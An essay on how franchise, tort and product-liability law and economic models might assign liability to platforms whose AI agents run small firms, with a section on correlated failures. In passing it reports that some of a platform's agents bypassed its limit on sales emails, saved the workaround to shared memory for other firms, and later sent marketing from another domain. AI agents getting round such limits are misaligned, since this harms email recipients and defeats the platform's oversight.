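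The outcome depended heavily on what the judges treated as the cause of the harm. The appeal court had considered the massage, which Massage Heights controlled in detail, while the Supreme Court considered the hiring, which Massage Heights did not control. Hagman also argued that the company should have ended its franchises with the same owner, because it had received reports of twelve assaults at his locations. The court held that Massage Heights had no duty to use its contracts to override the franchisee's hiring decisions. A franchisor in Texas can apparently know a good deal about a dangerous unit without becoming responsible for it. By contrast, a Delaware court in 2024 let a similar claim proceed against Massage Envy, which alleged, among other things, that the franchisor kept a central store of all its units' reports of sexual assault.

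The Texas judges contrasted Hagman's case with one a customer had won. In *Read v. Scott Fetzer* (1998), a vacuum cleaner manufacturer sold only through independent distributors and required their salespeople to demonstrate the product in customers' homes. One salesman sexually assaulted a customer. The manufacturer hadn't hired him, but it had required home visits, so it had a duty to take reasonable care over how they were carried out.

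Polsia resembles the vacuum maker more than the massage chain. It made emailing strangers a standard sales method and built the software that sends the emails. It could not defend itself by pointing to a gap in a manual, as the water park's franchisor did, because the agents decide for themselves how to handle any task the instructions don't cover.

Texas also recognises negligent undertaking. Someone who provides a service they know is needed to protect another person must use reasonable care, and is liable if their carelessness increases the risk of physical harm or if harm results because somebody relied on them. Massage Heights won here too, because asking a franchisee to reduce a danger doesn't count as undertaking to reduce it. A platform that checks outgoing messages is doing the work itself. If it told owners that its software screens all medical advice, and an owner stopped reading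 the messages as a result, a customer injured by bad advice could argue that the platform had undertaken the screening and done it carelessly. But the doctrine as the Texas court stated it concerns physical harm, so it would do little for someone who lost only money.

### Whose conduct it is when software does the work

All these franchise cases involve a person who did something wrong, such as a driver who turned carelessly or a therapist who assaulted a client. Vicarious liability makes a company responsible for what that person did. When an AI agent sends a harmful message, there may be no person who did wrong. The AI agent can't be a legal agent or a defendant, and the owner may have been asleep. A court could decide that the AI-run firm is the platform's legal agent and still find that nobody at the firm was negligent.

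Treating the message as the platform's own conduct would make it easier to connect the platform to the harm, but it may make the case harder to win, because the victim would then have to prove that the platform had been careless. Suppose an agent answers 100,000 customer questions correctly and then wrongly tells a customer that a cake contains no nuts. The platform may be able to show that it tested the agent thoroughly and had no warning of the error. If a shop assistant had given the same answer without looking at the label, the customer would need to prove only that the assistant was careless, and the shop would have to pay however well it had trained its staff.

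A court could avoid this difference by holding the platform responsible if the answer would have been careless coming from an employee. This would extend vicarious liability to software by analogy. A judge who wanted to stay closer to existing law could ask whether the platform was careless in building, testing or supervising the agent. The victim might also argue that the software is a defective product, as Dean unsuccessfully argued about Uber's app.

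The table applies the tests to four invented examples.

| What went wrong | Who controlled the cause | Could the victim have relied on the platform's name? | Possible carelessness by the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent invents a health benefit for an advertisement | The platform, through its agent | Only if the advertisement or website used the name and the buyer trusted it | Not checking advertisements for medical claims |
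| An agent's code exposes customers' addresses | The platform, through its agent | Only if customers chose the firm because of the platform | Releasing code without a security test |
| An owner tells an agent to email people who have unsubscribed | Both: the owner gave the order and the agent carried it out | No | Letting an owner's instruction override the unsubscribe list |
| An owner sells a supplement contaminated at home | The owner | Only if the platform vouched for the firm | Probably none, unless it knew that customers had fallen ill |

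In the first two cases, a platform would struggle to argue that someone else was in control. The victim would still have to show either that the platform was careless or that a court should judge software as it would an employee.

### The owner's instructions and the terms of service

Platforms can reply, as Cera does, that they only supply a tool. The owner chooses the goal, can send instructions at any time and accepts terms of service before the agents start work. If an owner orders an agent to lie about a product, blaming the platform looks a little like blaming the maker of a word processor for a libel written with it.

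The comparison is fair when the owner wrote the lie, but much less so when the owner clicked "Surprise me" and the agent chose the product and wrote everything about it. The reply also depends on the assumption that the owner and the platform can't both be responsible. A lawyer could describe the platform as the owner's legal agent, since it acts on the owner's behalf and at least nominally under the owner's control. That might make the owner vicariously liable, but it would not excuse the platform, because someone who does wrong on another's behalf is generally still liable for it.

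Uber has relied on a similar argument with little success. In September 2026 an arbitrator awarded $40 million to the parents of a 23-year-old passenger struck and killed by another vehicle after her driver pulled over beside a highway in southern California. The arbitrator found Uber vicariously liable for the driver's negligence and rejected its argument that it was a technology platform, according to Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver's negligence* (2026). Uber had also argued that it was not responsible for a contractor's actions, as Sumagaysay (2026) reported in *Uber ordered to pay $40 million after stranded passenger killed on highway*. An arbitrator's award sets no precedent, but in this case the company's description of itself did not protect it from liability.

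A federal appeals court also looked at a franchisor's marketing in *Vazquez v. Jan-Pro*, a dispute over whether people who had bought cleaning franchises were really employees. Jan-Pro maintained that its business was franchising, but the court pointed out that its websites and advertisements described a cleaning business, O'Callaghan and colleagues write. The court was applying a different legal test, from employment law, but its reasoning would be awkward for a platform that tells a court it is a tool but advertises software that runs a company around the clock.

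Terms of service are unlikely to settle the matter either. Domino's contract with Robizza said that the two were independent contractors and that Domino's would not be liable for damage done while employees were "making or returning from making deliveries". Coryell's accident fit that description almost exactly, but Domino's still lost. Coryell had never signed the contract. Even King, who would have ruled for Domino's, agreed that the clause was not decisive, though she thought it was consistent with the rest of the agreement.

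Such clauses do have some influence. Perkins and colleagues note that courts routinely cite them when ruling for franchisors, and the Texas judges in Hagman's case relied heavily on the clause that made the franchisee "solely responsible for all employment decisions". But that clause matched the facts, because the franchisee had hired Rubio. Terms that made an owner solely responsible for every email would not match the facts if the platform's agents wrote and sent the emails overnight. The Texas court also looks at who actually exercised control, regardless of the contract's terms.

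A platform could try to shift some control to owners by requiring them to approve each message before it goes out. Owners who read the messages and sometimes reject them do share control, but if they approve fifty at a time without opening them, a court that looks at actual practice may give the approvals little weight. Requiring approval would also undermine the service's main attraction.

Terms of service are more effective between the platform and the owner. They can require the owner to reimburse the platform for any damages it owes because of the firm. Franchisors use such indemnities too, and a franchisee with a restaurant, insurance and a house may be able to honour one. An owner who has invested $50 a month may have no money to reimburse the platform. An absent owner also can't easily promise that the firm will obey the law, since the platform's agents decide most of what it does.

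An owner's instructions can excuse a platform only so far, as happened when some Polsia agents bypassed the limit on sales emails. The owner who first asked for a way around the limit shares the blame for that firm's emails. But agents then bypassed it for other firms, and Polsia could not attribute those emails to the owners' instructions unless they had asked for it too.

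## Which liability rule makes a platform watch its firms

The threat of a lawsuit makes a business careful only if the business has something to lose. Suppose an AI-run firm with $2,000 in assets has a 2% chance each year of doing $100,000 of damage, and spending $500 on care, such as a better AI model and a second check of its work, would cut the chance to 0.5%. The expected harm would fall from $2,000 to $500, so the care is worth $1,500 to society, three times what it costs. But because the firm can't pay out more than the $2,000 it has, its own expected payment would fall only from $40 to $10, and few owners would spend $500 to save $30.

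Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) credits Steven Shavell with the first rigorous account of it, in 1986. Businesses that can't pay for the harm they cause take too little care and engage in risky activities too often. In this example, a firm would need more than $33,000 in assets before the care paid for itself. An owner who hasn't registered a company could also lose savings or a house. But the platform makes the main decisions about care, such as which AI model to use and how often to check its work.

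### Three rules for the platform

A platform could take the same care, and it usually has more money than the firm. Whether it takes that care depends on when the law makes it pay.

Under a control rule, the platform pays damages only if it controlled the firm. Suppose a court would treat watching the firm as control. A platform that watches then spends $500 on care and can still expect to pay $500 in damages, while a platform that doesn't watch pays nothing.

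Under strict liability, the platform pays for the harm however careful it was. Its expected cost is again $1,000 if it watches its firms, but $2,000 if it doesn't. Under a reasonable-steps rule, the platform pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. It spends $500 and owes no damages if it watches, but can expect to pay $2,000 if it doesn't.

| Rule | Platform's cost if it watches | Platform's cost if it looks away | Cheaper choice |
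|---|---|---|---|
| Control: liable only if it controls the firm | $1,000 | $0 | Look away |
| Strict: always liable | $1,000 | $2,000 | Watch |
| Reasonable steps: liable unless it took them | $500 | $2,000 | Watch |

Only the control rule makes a platform better off not watching its firms. Under every rule, the total cost to society of care and remaining harm is $1,000 if the platform watches and $2,000 if it doesn't.

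Strict liability and the reasonable-steps rule lead to the same care, but under the reasonable-steps rule the victims, not the platform, bear the remaining $500 of harm. This can lead a platform to run too many firms. Keeping a firm that brings in $700 a year, for example, earns the platform $200 under the reasonable-steps rule but loses it $300 under strict liability. The platform should close the firm unless it is worth at least $300 to its owner and customers. Hua and Spier's *Platform Liability Rules* (2023) likewise finds that both strict liability and negligence can motivate platforms to take efficient care, and notes that a platform with more users also does more harm.

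The table assumes every victim sues and wins. In practice, many never learn who harmed them, or have lost too little to hire a lawyer. In this example, strict liability makes care worthwhile for the platform only if it has to pay for more than a third of the harm. Under the reasonable-steps rule the threshold is a quarter, because a platform that takes care owes nothing. Neither rule would do much to reduce unwanted sales email if hardly any recipients would sue over it.

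The control rule's figures also fit a restaurant chain better than a platform. A chain that stops inspecting kitchens has less control over them, but a platform whose agents write a firm's advertisements controls the wording whether or not anyone checks it. A court may therefore hold the platform liable even if it doesn't check. If so, its costs are the same as under strict liability, and it has a reason to check.

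A platform can still benefit from not monitoring a firm whose owner does part of the work. If an owner makes a food supplement at home, a platform that inspects the recipe may take on liability it could otherwise have avoided. A platform could also give up control on paper, for example by having a separate company with few assets operate the agents.

### Why liability can discourage oversight

As Elmore explains, Alan Sykes argued in 1988 that making both companies liable is particularly efficient when the smaller one can't pay, because the loss would otherwise fall on innocent people. If the smaller company can pay, the larger one can recover the money from it. Sykes also criticised limits on employers' liability that reward a company for handing risky work to contractors with no assets.

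*Beyond Master-Servant* (Arlen and MacLeod, 2005) explains how liability rules can discourage control. An organisation is normally liable for wrongs committed by its employees but not by independent contractors. If it supervises contractors closely, a court may decide that they are really employees. The organisation may therefore avoid direct control even when direct control would be the cheapest way to prevent harm. It also has a reason to choose contractors who can't pay damages.

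Strict liability removes this reason for avoiding control, but Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman showed in 1997 that it can still discourage monitoring, because a company that investigates misconduct may produce the evidence that victims need to sue it. Suppose that victims can prove only 10% of the harm when the platform keeps no records, but 50% when it watches and records what its agents do. Watching then costs the platform $750 ($500 for care and $250 in expected damages), while not watching costs $200, so the platform has a financial reason not to watch and to delete its agents' logs as soon as it can.

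Arlen and Kraakman preferred a duty to monitor, with lower liability for companies that fulfil it. Such a duty also makes a company's threats more believable, because a franchisee may not take a warning about inspections seriously if it knows that investigating would only increase the franchisor's liability. Elmore doubts that strict liability always has this effect, and thinks franchisors may be just as likely to police violations aggressively and settle them in private. That would protect future victims but keep past violations from the public.

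### Whether franchisors really stepped back

American franchisors have made the argument about control most loudly in a dispute over employment law. If two companies jointly control a worker's conditions, the law may treat both as employers and make each liable for unpaid wages. In 2015 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the right to organise, widened its own test for joint employers in a case about the waste company Browning-Ferris, so that indirect control or an unused right to control could count. The Board later narrowed the test and then widened it again, but a federal court in Texas struck down the wider version in 2024.

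Franchisors warned that they would have to withdraw help from their franchisees, and there is some evidence that they did. Elmore cites Tamra Kennedy, a franchisee who told a congressional hearing that her franchisor would no longer supply employee handbooks, although it had the expertise to write them. Emerson observes that franchisors "tread lightly" when they design oversight, to avoid controlling daily operations. Lawyers advise this, and it helped the water park franchisor in court that it had said nothing about chlorination.

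This evidence is weak because Kennedy was testifying at a hearing on a bill to narrow the joint-employer test, and a missing handbook doesn't show that franchisors inspected less often. A convincing study would compare franchisors' inspections before and after a change in the law, ideally using franchisors that the change didn't affect as a comparison group.

Domino's behaviour suggests that any retreat from control has limits. It still had detailed standards more than 20 years after the Florida ruling on its manual, so the benefit to the brand was evidently worth the legal risk. Franchisors are more likely to stop controlling matters that customers rarely notice, such as wages. A platform has less of a brand to protect, so the legal risk might influence it more.

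Hospitals offer a more encouraging comparison. According to Elmore, patients didn't suffer when courts held hospitals liable for independent doctors' mistakes, though critics had predicted they would. Hospitals built the legal standards into how they select doctors and used malpractice claims to improve safety. But franchisors differ from hospitals because they can sell a brand without checking what franchisees pay their workers, while a hospital can't easily treat patients without knowing what its doctors do.

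Employment law matters less for AI-run firms, because AI agents earn no wages and the law doesn't treat them as employees. It would matter more if a firm hired people, such as freelancers to finish work the agents can't.

### How much of the harm a platform should pay for

Hua and Spier model a platform that hosts safe and harmful firms but can't tell them apart without auditing them. Audits cost money and catch some of the harmful firms, which the platform can then block. The platform charges every firm the same price for each interaction with a user. Harmful firms make more from each interaction, perhaps because they cut corners.

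As an invented example, suppose each accident does $1,000 of harm, and accidents happen in 10% of a harmful firm's dealings and 1% of a safe firm's. Each dealing is worth $60 to a harmful firm and $50 to a safe one. A safe firm is worth hosting because its $50 gain exceeds the $10 of expected harm. A harmful firm gains $60 but does $100 of expected harm, so society loses an average of $40 per dealing.

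If the firms have no money to pay damages, a price of $55 would drive out the safe firms but not the harmful ones, so the platform charges $50. If the platform isn't liable either, it earns $50 from each dealing by a harmful firm and has no reason to look for such firms.

Now suppose that the platform must pay the full $1,000 for each accident. It loses $50 on each harmful dealing, the $50 price minus $100 in expected damages. This is $10 more than society loses, because the platform ignores the $10 that the harmful firm gains after paying the price. The platform therefore spends slightly too much on audits. If it had to pay $900 per accident, it would lose $40 on each harmful dealing, exactly what society loses. In Hua and Spier's notation, the best amount is

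w_p = d − w_s − (1 − θ_g/θ_b)(ŵ − w_s)

where d is the harm, w_s is what the firm itself pays, and θ_g and θ_b are the chances of an accident at a safe and a harmful firm. ŵ is the payment by firms at which both kinds value the platform equally, which is about $111 here. The formula applies as long as the firms pay no more than that. With w_s = 0, it gives $900.

If firms could pay more than $111 per accident, harmful firms would value the platform less than safe ones do, and a high enough price would keep the harmful firms out. The platform might still prefer a low price that attracts both kinds, so some platform liability could be useful. If firms could pay for all the harm, the platform's liability would be unnecessary.

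The case for platform liability also weakens when the victims are customers who understand the risk. They would pay less for products on a dangerous platform, so the platform could charge its firms less. If customers can also see how thoroughly the platform checks its firms, Hua and Spier find that liability adds nothing and may do harm. Customers of a Polsia firm can't see this, and people who receive unwanted email aren't buying anything, so they can't respond to the risk by paying less.

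In Hua and Spier's model, firms are already safe or harmful when they reach the platform, which can only keep the harmful ones out. Polsia's agents, however, do much of the work that determines whether a firm is harmful, so Polsia can often correct a fault instead of closing the firm. This strengthens the case for holding it liable.

American law has often protected platforms instead. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields them from liability for content their users create. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that economics no longer justifies such a broad shield, since platforms can profit from bad actors and can now use automated monitoring to stop them. Before applying the shield to Polsia, a court would have to decide whether an advertisement written by Polsia's agent counts as the owner's content.

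Courts have disagreed about whether Amazon is liable for defective goods that other companies sell on its site. In 2019 a federal appeals court decided that Amazon wasn't strictly liable for another company's product because it was not a traditional seller. Two years later a California court held it liable for a hoverboard that an overseas seller had shipped directly to the customer, partly because Amazon was "well situated" to take cost-effective precautions. That reasoning is close to the economists', and it applies even more strongly to a platform that runs the seller's business.

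### Australia's reasonable-steps rule

Section 558B of Australia's Fair Work Act sets a reasonable-steps rule for franchisors. The Parliament of Australia's *Coffee franchisor in a froth* recounts that in 2017 Parliament made franchisors liable for certain violations by their franchisees, after an inquiry found that some 7-Eleven franchisees systematically underpaid migrant workers.

A franchisor is liable when a franchisee breaks one of the listed employment rules if the franchisor has "a significant degree of influence or control" over the franchisee's affairs and knew or could reasonably have known that the violation, or one like it, was likely. It has a defence if it took reasonable steps to prevent such violations. A court can consider the franchisor's resources, its power over the conduct in question, whether it taught franchisees the rules, how it checked compliance, how it handled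 complaints, and whether its contracts encouraged franchisees to obey the law.

The first penalties came in June 2024, against the Australian franchisor of the bakery chain 85 Degrees. The Federal Court of Australia's *Fair Work Ombudsman v 85 Degrees Coffee Australia Pty Ltd* (2024) describes a company that had the means to detect its franchisees' violations. It could audit their records and send in "mystery customers", and it monitored their sales and profits. In 2015 it had admitted similar violations as an employer. It also knew that its franchisees spoke limited English and had little knowledge of Australian workplace law.

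In February 2019, after learning that the regulator was auditing the franchisees, 85 Degrees had its lawyers write to them. The lawyers stressed the importance of obeying employment law but didn't explain what it required, and they cited two sets of pay rules that didn't apply to the franchisees. The regulator had told 85 Degrees about specific violations by 1 April, but the company didn't send franchisees links to useful guidance until September. It left out one franchisee, which kept breaking the law.

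The franchisees had underpaid nine workers by a total of A$32,321 and repaid them after the audit. The court fined 85 Degrees A$1.44 million, about 45 times as much. According to the Fair Work Ombudsman's *85 Degrees franchisor penalised $1.44 million* (2024), the regulator took none of the franchisees to court. A penalty that large can make up for a low chance of detection. If the regulator caught only one such franchisor in 45, the average penalty per offender would still roughly equal the underpayment. But if regulators catch most offenders, penalties far above the harm can lead companies to take excessive precautions.

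In America, the right to audit a franchisee's records can help a victim prove that the franchisor had control. In Australia, 85 Degrees had no defence because it hadn't used that right effectively. The Australian rule still depends partly on control, because it doesn't cover a franchisor without significant influence. A franchisor could try to escape the rule by giving up all its influence, but it would then lose control of its brand. Giving up influence would be even harder for a platform whose agents run the firms.

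A second case shows how the rule works when the franchisee can't pay. The regulator alleges that a Bakers Delight franchisee in Tasmania underpaid 142 mostly young workers by A$1.25 million, and it wants the franchisor held liable for A$642,162 of that, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *franchisors on notice*. The franchisee is in liquidation, and its liquidators haven't taken part in the case. Section 558B allows the regulator to pursue the franchisor without first getting an order against the franchisee.

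Under Australian law, an employer who failed to keep proper records must disprove an allegation about pay. In *Bakers Delight Holdings Ltd v Fair Work Ombudsman* (2025), the Federal Court of Australia allowed the regulator to use this presumption in its case against Bakers Delight, the franchisor, to prove that a franchisee had underpaid workers. Bakers Delight had objected. The court had not yet decided whether the company was liable, and the company disputes that it had enough influence to come under the liability rule.

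A similar presumption would be useful against a platform that deletes its agents' logs. If missing logs counted against the platform, keeping no records would no longer protect it.

Elmore warns that the United States couldn't simply add a reasonable-steps rule to its existing law. A vague duty would encourage franchisors to make gestures such as the lawyers' letter, while a specific duty to monitor might produce the evidence of control that makes a franchisor liable for everything else. Congress or a regulator could provide a safe harbour, a rule barring courts from treating the required monitoring as evidence of control.

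Trucking has a precedent for such a safe harbour. Federal rules require trucking companies to control the vehicles they lease, and a 1992 regulation clarifies that this requirement isn't meant to determine whether the driver is an employee. Courts have followed it. But Elmore points out that a safe harbour also takes evidence away from victims who have a good case. If a platform's safe harbour covered only the checking of messages, victims could still use the fact that the platform's agents wrote them.

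### Software as a product in the European Union

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, liability doesn't depend on who controls the firm. The directive applies from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. If a defect in a product injures someone, the manufacturer is liable even if it was careful. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but doesn't need to have bought anything from the manufacturer. Contract terms can't remove the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

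This could make a platform liable as the manufacturer of its agents, and perhaps of the software they write. If an agent writes an app that controls a heater, and a bug starts a fire in a customer's house, the customer could sue the platform without showing that the platform tested the app badly. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the cause was an update under its control or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A platform that changes its agents every week could rarely use this defence.

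The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy. It therefore leaves out leaked addresses, unwanted email, and misleading advertisements that cost people only money, which are among the harms that AI-run firms are most likely to cause. Wrong advice that makes someone ill is a harder case, because the directive doesn't treat information as a product. A platform might argue that the advice was information and that the software producing it worked as intended.

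The directive also helps victims prove their claims. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose what it knows, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. These presumptions can be rebutted, so a platform has a reason to keep records showing that its software was safe.

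The maker of the underlying AI model may be liable too, as the supplier of a defective component. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* why responsibility is hard to assign along this chain. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how others will use it, while the user knows the purpose but may not know the weaknesses. If one party were liable for everything, it would be liable for things it couldn't know or control. This objection applies less to a platform like Polsia, which chooses the model, instructs the agents and can see the results, than to an ordinary shop that uses somebody else's AI assistant.

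### When nobody seems to own the firm

A victim of an AI-run firm must first find someone to sue. An AI agent can't be a defendant, and an unregistered firm isn't legally separate from its owner. The victim may know only the name of a website. The platform may know little more than the owner's email address, although payment records can help identify the owner.

Even if the victim can identify the owner, the owner may have a good defence. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates further agents, which reproduce copyrighted material on a large scale. The user's instruction may be too general to make the user directly liable for copyright infringement, and the user may not be able to supervise the agents well enough to be vicariously liable.

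Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts could treat the system's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safeguards as evidence of what the people behind it intended, foresaw and did to prevent harm. On a platform like Polsia, much of this evidence would concern the platform's choices, since an owner who clicks "Surprise me" sets neither the goals nor the safeguards.

When an owner stops paying, the abandoned firm may leave behind customer data or a web page that still takes orders. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, proposes that AI should belong to its originator if others can trace that person. If they can't, and the AI runs on a large hosting company's servers, it should go to the first person who gains access and takes custody. Where ownership would cost more than it is worth, the government or a charity could pay a bounty to whoever takes over.

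Fagan is mainly concerned with software that earns money and pays no tax. A failed firm has debts and angry customers, so nobody would race to claim it. A new owner also wouldn't compensate people the firm had already harmed. Polsia already holds the servers of its abandoned firms, so it can shut them down more easily than a bounty hunter could find them.

The Product Liability Directive has a more practical rule for victims who can't identify a manufacturer or another responsible company in the EU. A distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. The same applies to some online marketplaces if an ordinary consumer would think the marketplace itself was supplying the product. A similar rule for AI-run firms would make the platform either identify a firm's owner or be sued in the owner's place, so the platform would have a reason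 to check who its customers are before its agents start work. But identifying the owner would do little for a victim if the owner had no money.

### Companies run by AI

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, a new legal entity that people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Each official act would need a digital certificate unique to that A-corp. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents, such as permission to spend up to $100 on advertising.

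The certificate would connect every act to an identifiable human owner, so injured people would know whom to sue. The owner could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would adopt the system voluntarily, so they discuss making it mandatory.

They also expect A-corps to make the AI agents themselves more careful. An agent needs computing power and money to achieve almost any goal, and an A-corp that loses a lawsuit has less of both. Its AI manager would therefore avoid causing harm, and would share control only with agents it trusted to pursue the same goal. A-corps that chose badly would run out of resources and disappear.

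A strong objection is that A-corps could add to the number of firms with too little money to pay their victims. A platform could register 10,000 of them and leave each with $50, which is the most a victim could collect from any one firm. An A-corp with $2,000 would have as little reason to take care as the firm in the first example. The proposal could even leave victims worse off. The owner of an unregistered business is personally liable for its debts, but the owner of an A-corp might be liable only for personal carelessness, which is hard to show if the owner was asleep at the time.

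The threat of running out of money would also not work well for small firms. Most of Polsia's firms had no revenue to lose, so they would probably fail whether or not they obeyed the law. The same agents would manage thousands of A-corps, so losing one would barely affect them. No one has proven that today's agents become more careful when their resources are at risk.

Lawmakers could require each A-corp to hold a minimum amount of money. The minimum would have to be about $33,000 per firm, or $330 million for 10,000 firms, to make the care in the first example worthwhile. Very few owners who pay $50 a month could afford that. A guarantee from the platform or an insurance policy would tie up less money. With a guarantee, however, the victim would again depend on the platform for payment, and the A-corp would mainly be a way to identify which firm had acted and who owned it.

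### What strict liability would cost

Making platforms pay for all the harm their firms do would raise prices. In the first example, strict liability costs a careful platform $1,000 a year for each firm, which would raise a $50 monthly subscription to about $133. The reasonable-steps rule costs the platform $500 a year, which would raise the subscription to about $92. The accident rates behind these figures are invented, but many hobbyists would probably give up at either price.

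Fewer firms would then exist, which isn't necessarily a loss. Some would close because their subscription now included the cost of harm they cause, which other people used to bear, and others because they were paying for harm caused by other firms. If every owner pays $133, someone who publishes a harmless newsletter subsidises someone who sells food supplements. Going by Hua and Spier's model, the newsletter might leave first if the supplement business makes more money. A platform could charge each firm according to its risk, but it would need to know that risk.

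Elmore similarly worries that franchisors held strictly liable for franchisees who can't pay might open fewer franchised units, or accept only people who can run several. A platform might likewise turn away owners without money. A milder rule would require victims to sue the firm first and make the larger company pay only if the firm couldn't. This would give a platform less reason to prefer owners who can't pay. But victims of most AI-run firms would have to pay for a lawsuit against a firm with no money before suing the platform.

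Over-blocking is harder to correct with prices. Suppose a firm sells cheap advice on growing vegetables. Each month the platform makes $20 from it, the owner makes $30, and customers get advice worth $150 more than they pay. The expected harm is $80. The firm does far more good than harm, but the platform and the owner together make only $50, so under strict liability the platform would close it unless customers agreed to pay more. A platform might also ban whole subjects, such as health or children's products, because this is cheaper than judging each firm.

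In principle, the platform could pay for only part of the harm, as with the $900 in Hua and Spier's model. A judge would struggle to calculate that share, because it depends on how much harmful and safe firms earn and how often each causes accidents. If audits sometimes block safe firms by mistake, the platform loses revenue from those firms and has less reason to audit. Hua and Spier find that the best level of liability is then at least as high as it would be without such mistakes.

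Strict liability also works only if the platform can pay. If Polsia still had all the $30 million it raised, it could cover 300 claims of $100,000. A platform with less funding might run out of money much sooner. A platform facing claims far beyond its assets is judgment-proof, like a small firm, and has the same reason to spend too little on care.

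## Failures that hit many AI-run firms at once

Polsia's agents used to share a memory. In the May interview with Mixergy, Cera said he had asked an AI model which ideas to borrow from OpenClaw, a popular open-source project for running AI agents. One suggestion was to let agents write down methods that worked. An agent at one company could then save a method as a "skill", and agents at other companies could look it up.

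The workaround for Polsia's limit on sales email spread from one firm to others through the agents' shared memory. The agent that found the method had saved it there, so when other customers asked the same question, their agents already had the answer, and some of those customers abused it. Cera blocked the method but left the shared memory in place. Agents saved more methods there, and eventually one found a way to send marketing from a second Polsia domain, which the platform used for its own messages to owners. People complained again, and Cera deleted all the memory files.

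A franchisee who finds a way to cheat has some reason to keep it secret, because the franchisor will stop it once many others use it. Polsia's agents had no such reason and wrote the method down for everyone.

This was a correlated failure, meaning that the firms tended to fail together because they shared a cause, in this case a memory. Firms on one platform may also share an AI model and the platform's instructions and suppliers, and their agents may copy one another.

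### How correlation changes a bad month

Suppose a platform runs 7,437 firms, the number active on Polsia in May, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. About 74 will fail in an average month, whether or not the failures are connected. But connected failures can push the total in a bad month further above that average than independent failures would.

Let N be the number of firms, p the chance that each one fails, and ρ the correlation between the failures of any two firms. If ρ is 0, one firm's failure makes another's no more likely. If ρ is 1, either all the firms fail or none do. Count a failure as 1 and anything else as 0. Each firm's result then has a variance of p(1 − p), and each pair of firms has a covariance of ρp(1 − p). Adding up the N variances and the N(N − 1) covariances, and dividing by N², gives the variance of the share of firms that fail:

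p(1 − p)[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

The 1/N in the brackets shrinks as the platform adds firms, but the rest approaches ρ. Multiplying the square root of the variance by N gives the standard deviation of the number of failures.

| Correlation ρ | Average number of failures | Standard deviation | Number of independent firms whose failure rate would vary as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 | 9 | 7,437 |
| 0.01 | 74 | 74 | 99 |
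| 0.1 | 74 | 234 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 523 | 2 |

If the firms fail independently, even 100 failures in a month would be unusual. If the correlation between their failures is only 0.1, several hundred would not be surprising, and the platform's failure rate would vary as much as that of ten independent firms.

The standard deviation still doesn't show how bad the worst month could be. Two hypothetical platforms could each have a 1% failure rate and a correlation of about 0.1. On the first, about 811 firms fail in roughly one month out of eleven, and none fail in the others. On the second, every firm fails in about one month out of a thousand, and about 67 fail in each of the others. The first platform's operator would soon learn to prepare for bad months, but the second platform could look safe for decades.

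Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that the same problem applies to groups of AI models. The correlations between each pair of models' errors don't determine how often all the models will be wrong together.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Polsia at first ran everything on Anthropic's models. Using models from several companies would make the firms less alike, but not by as much as one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes.

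*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same one a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. In another comparison of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

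The researchers also simulated employers that use AI to choose whom to interview. Twenty employers each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen applicants independently, only 0.3% would have gotten none. Some of the rejected applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, but probably not all of them.

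These models are now old, but newer ones behave similarly. Chen tested 15 models from nine providers and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.38 on a hard set of questions and 0.46 on an easier, mixed set. The correlations were almost as high between models from different providers as between models from the same provider. In a test of 67 models on 330 maths problems, all 67 got the same 17 problems wrong. That is 5.2% of the problems, over twice the 2.3% that the pairwise correlations predicted, although 17 problems are too few to make the ratio precise.

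None of these figures is an estimate of ρ for a platform, because the models all answered the same questions, while agents at different firms may be doing different tasks, such as writing to florists or repairing a checkout page. A weakness in the model makes two firms fail together only if it affects the work of both. For example, if a model is wrong about when customers can cancel an order, hundreds of online shops might break the same law.

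Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, gave the original formal argument that relying on one algorithm can be harmful even if nothing suddenly goes wrong. If an algorithm judges job applicants more accurately than any single employer does, each employer gains by adopting it. But once they all use it, they overlook the same good applicants, and the average quality of their hires can fall.

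The argument could also apply to the business ideas that Polsia's software picks for many of its users. Cera said that AI models tend to narrow their thinking when asked to design something. If the software keeps picking the same few ideas, its users' firms will compete with one another while better ideas go untried. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

Later research makes monoculture look less damaging to the quality of hiring decisions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared system can itself combine many algorithms. In its simulations of hiring, a shared combination did best, followed closely by separate algorithms, with a single shared algorithm further behind. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one type of hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there doesn't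 seem grave. These results offer little reassurance about a fault that stops every firm on the same day, because even a system that combines ten algorithms may run on one company's servers.

### Shared instructions and shared memory

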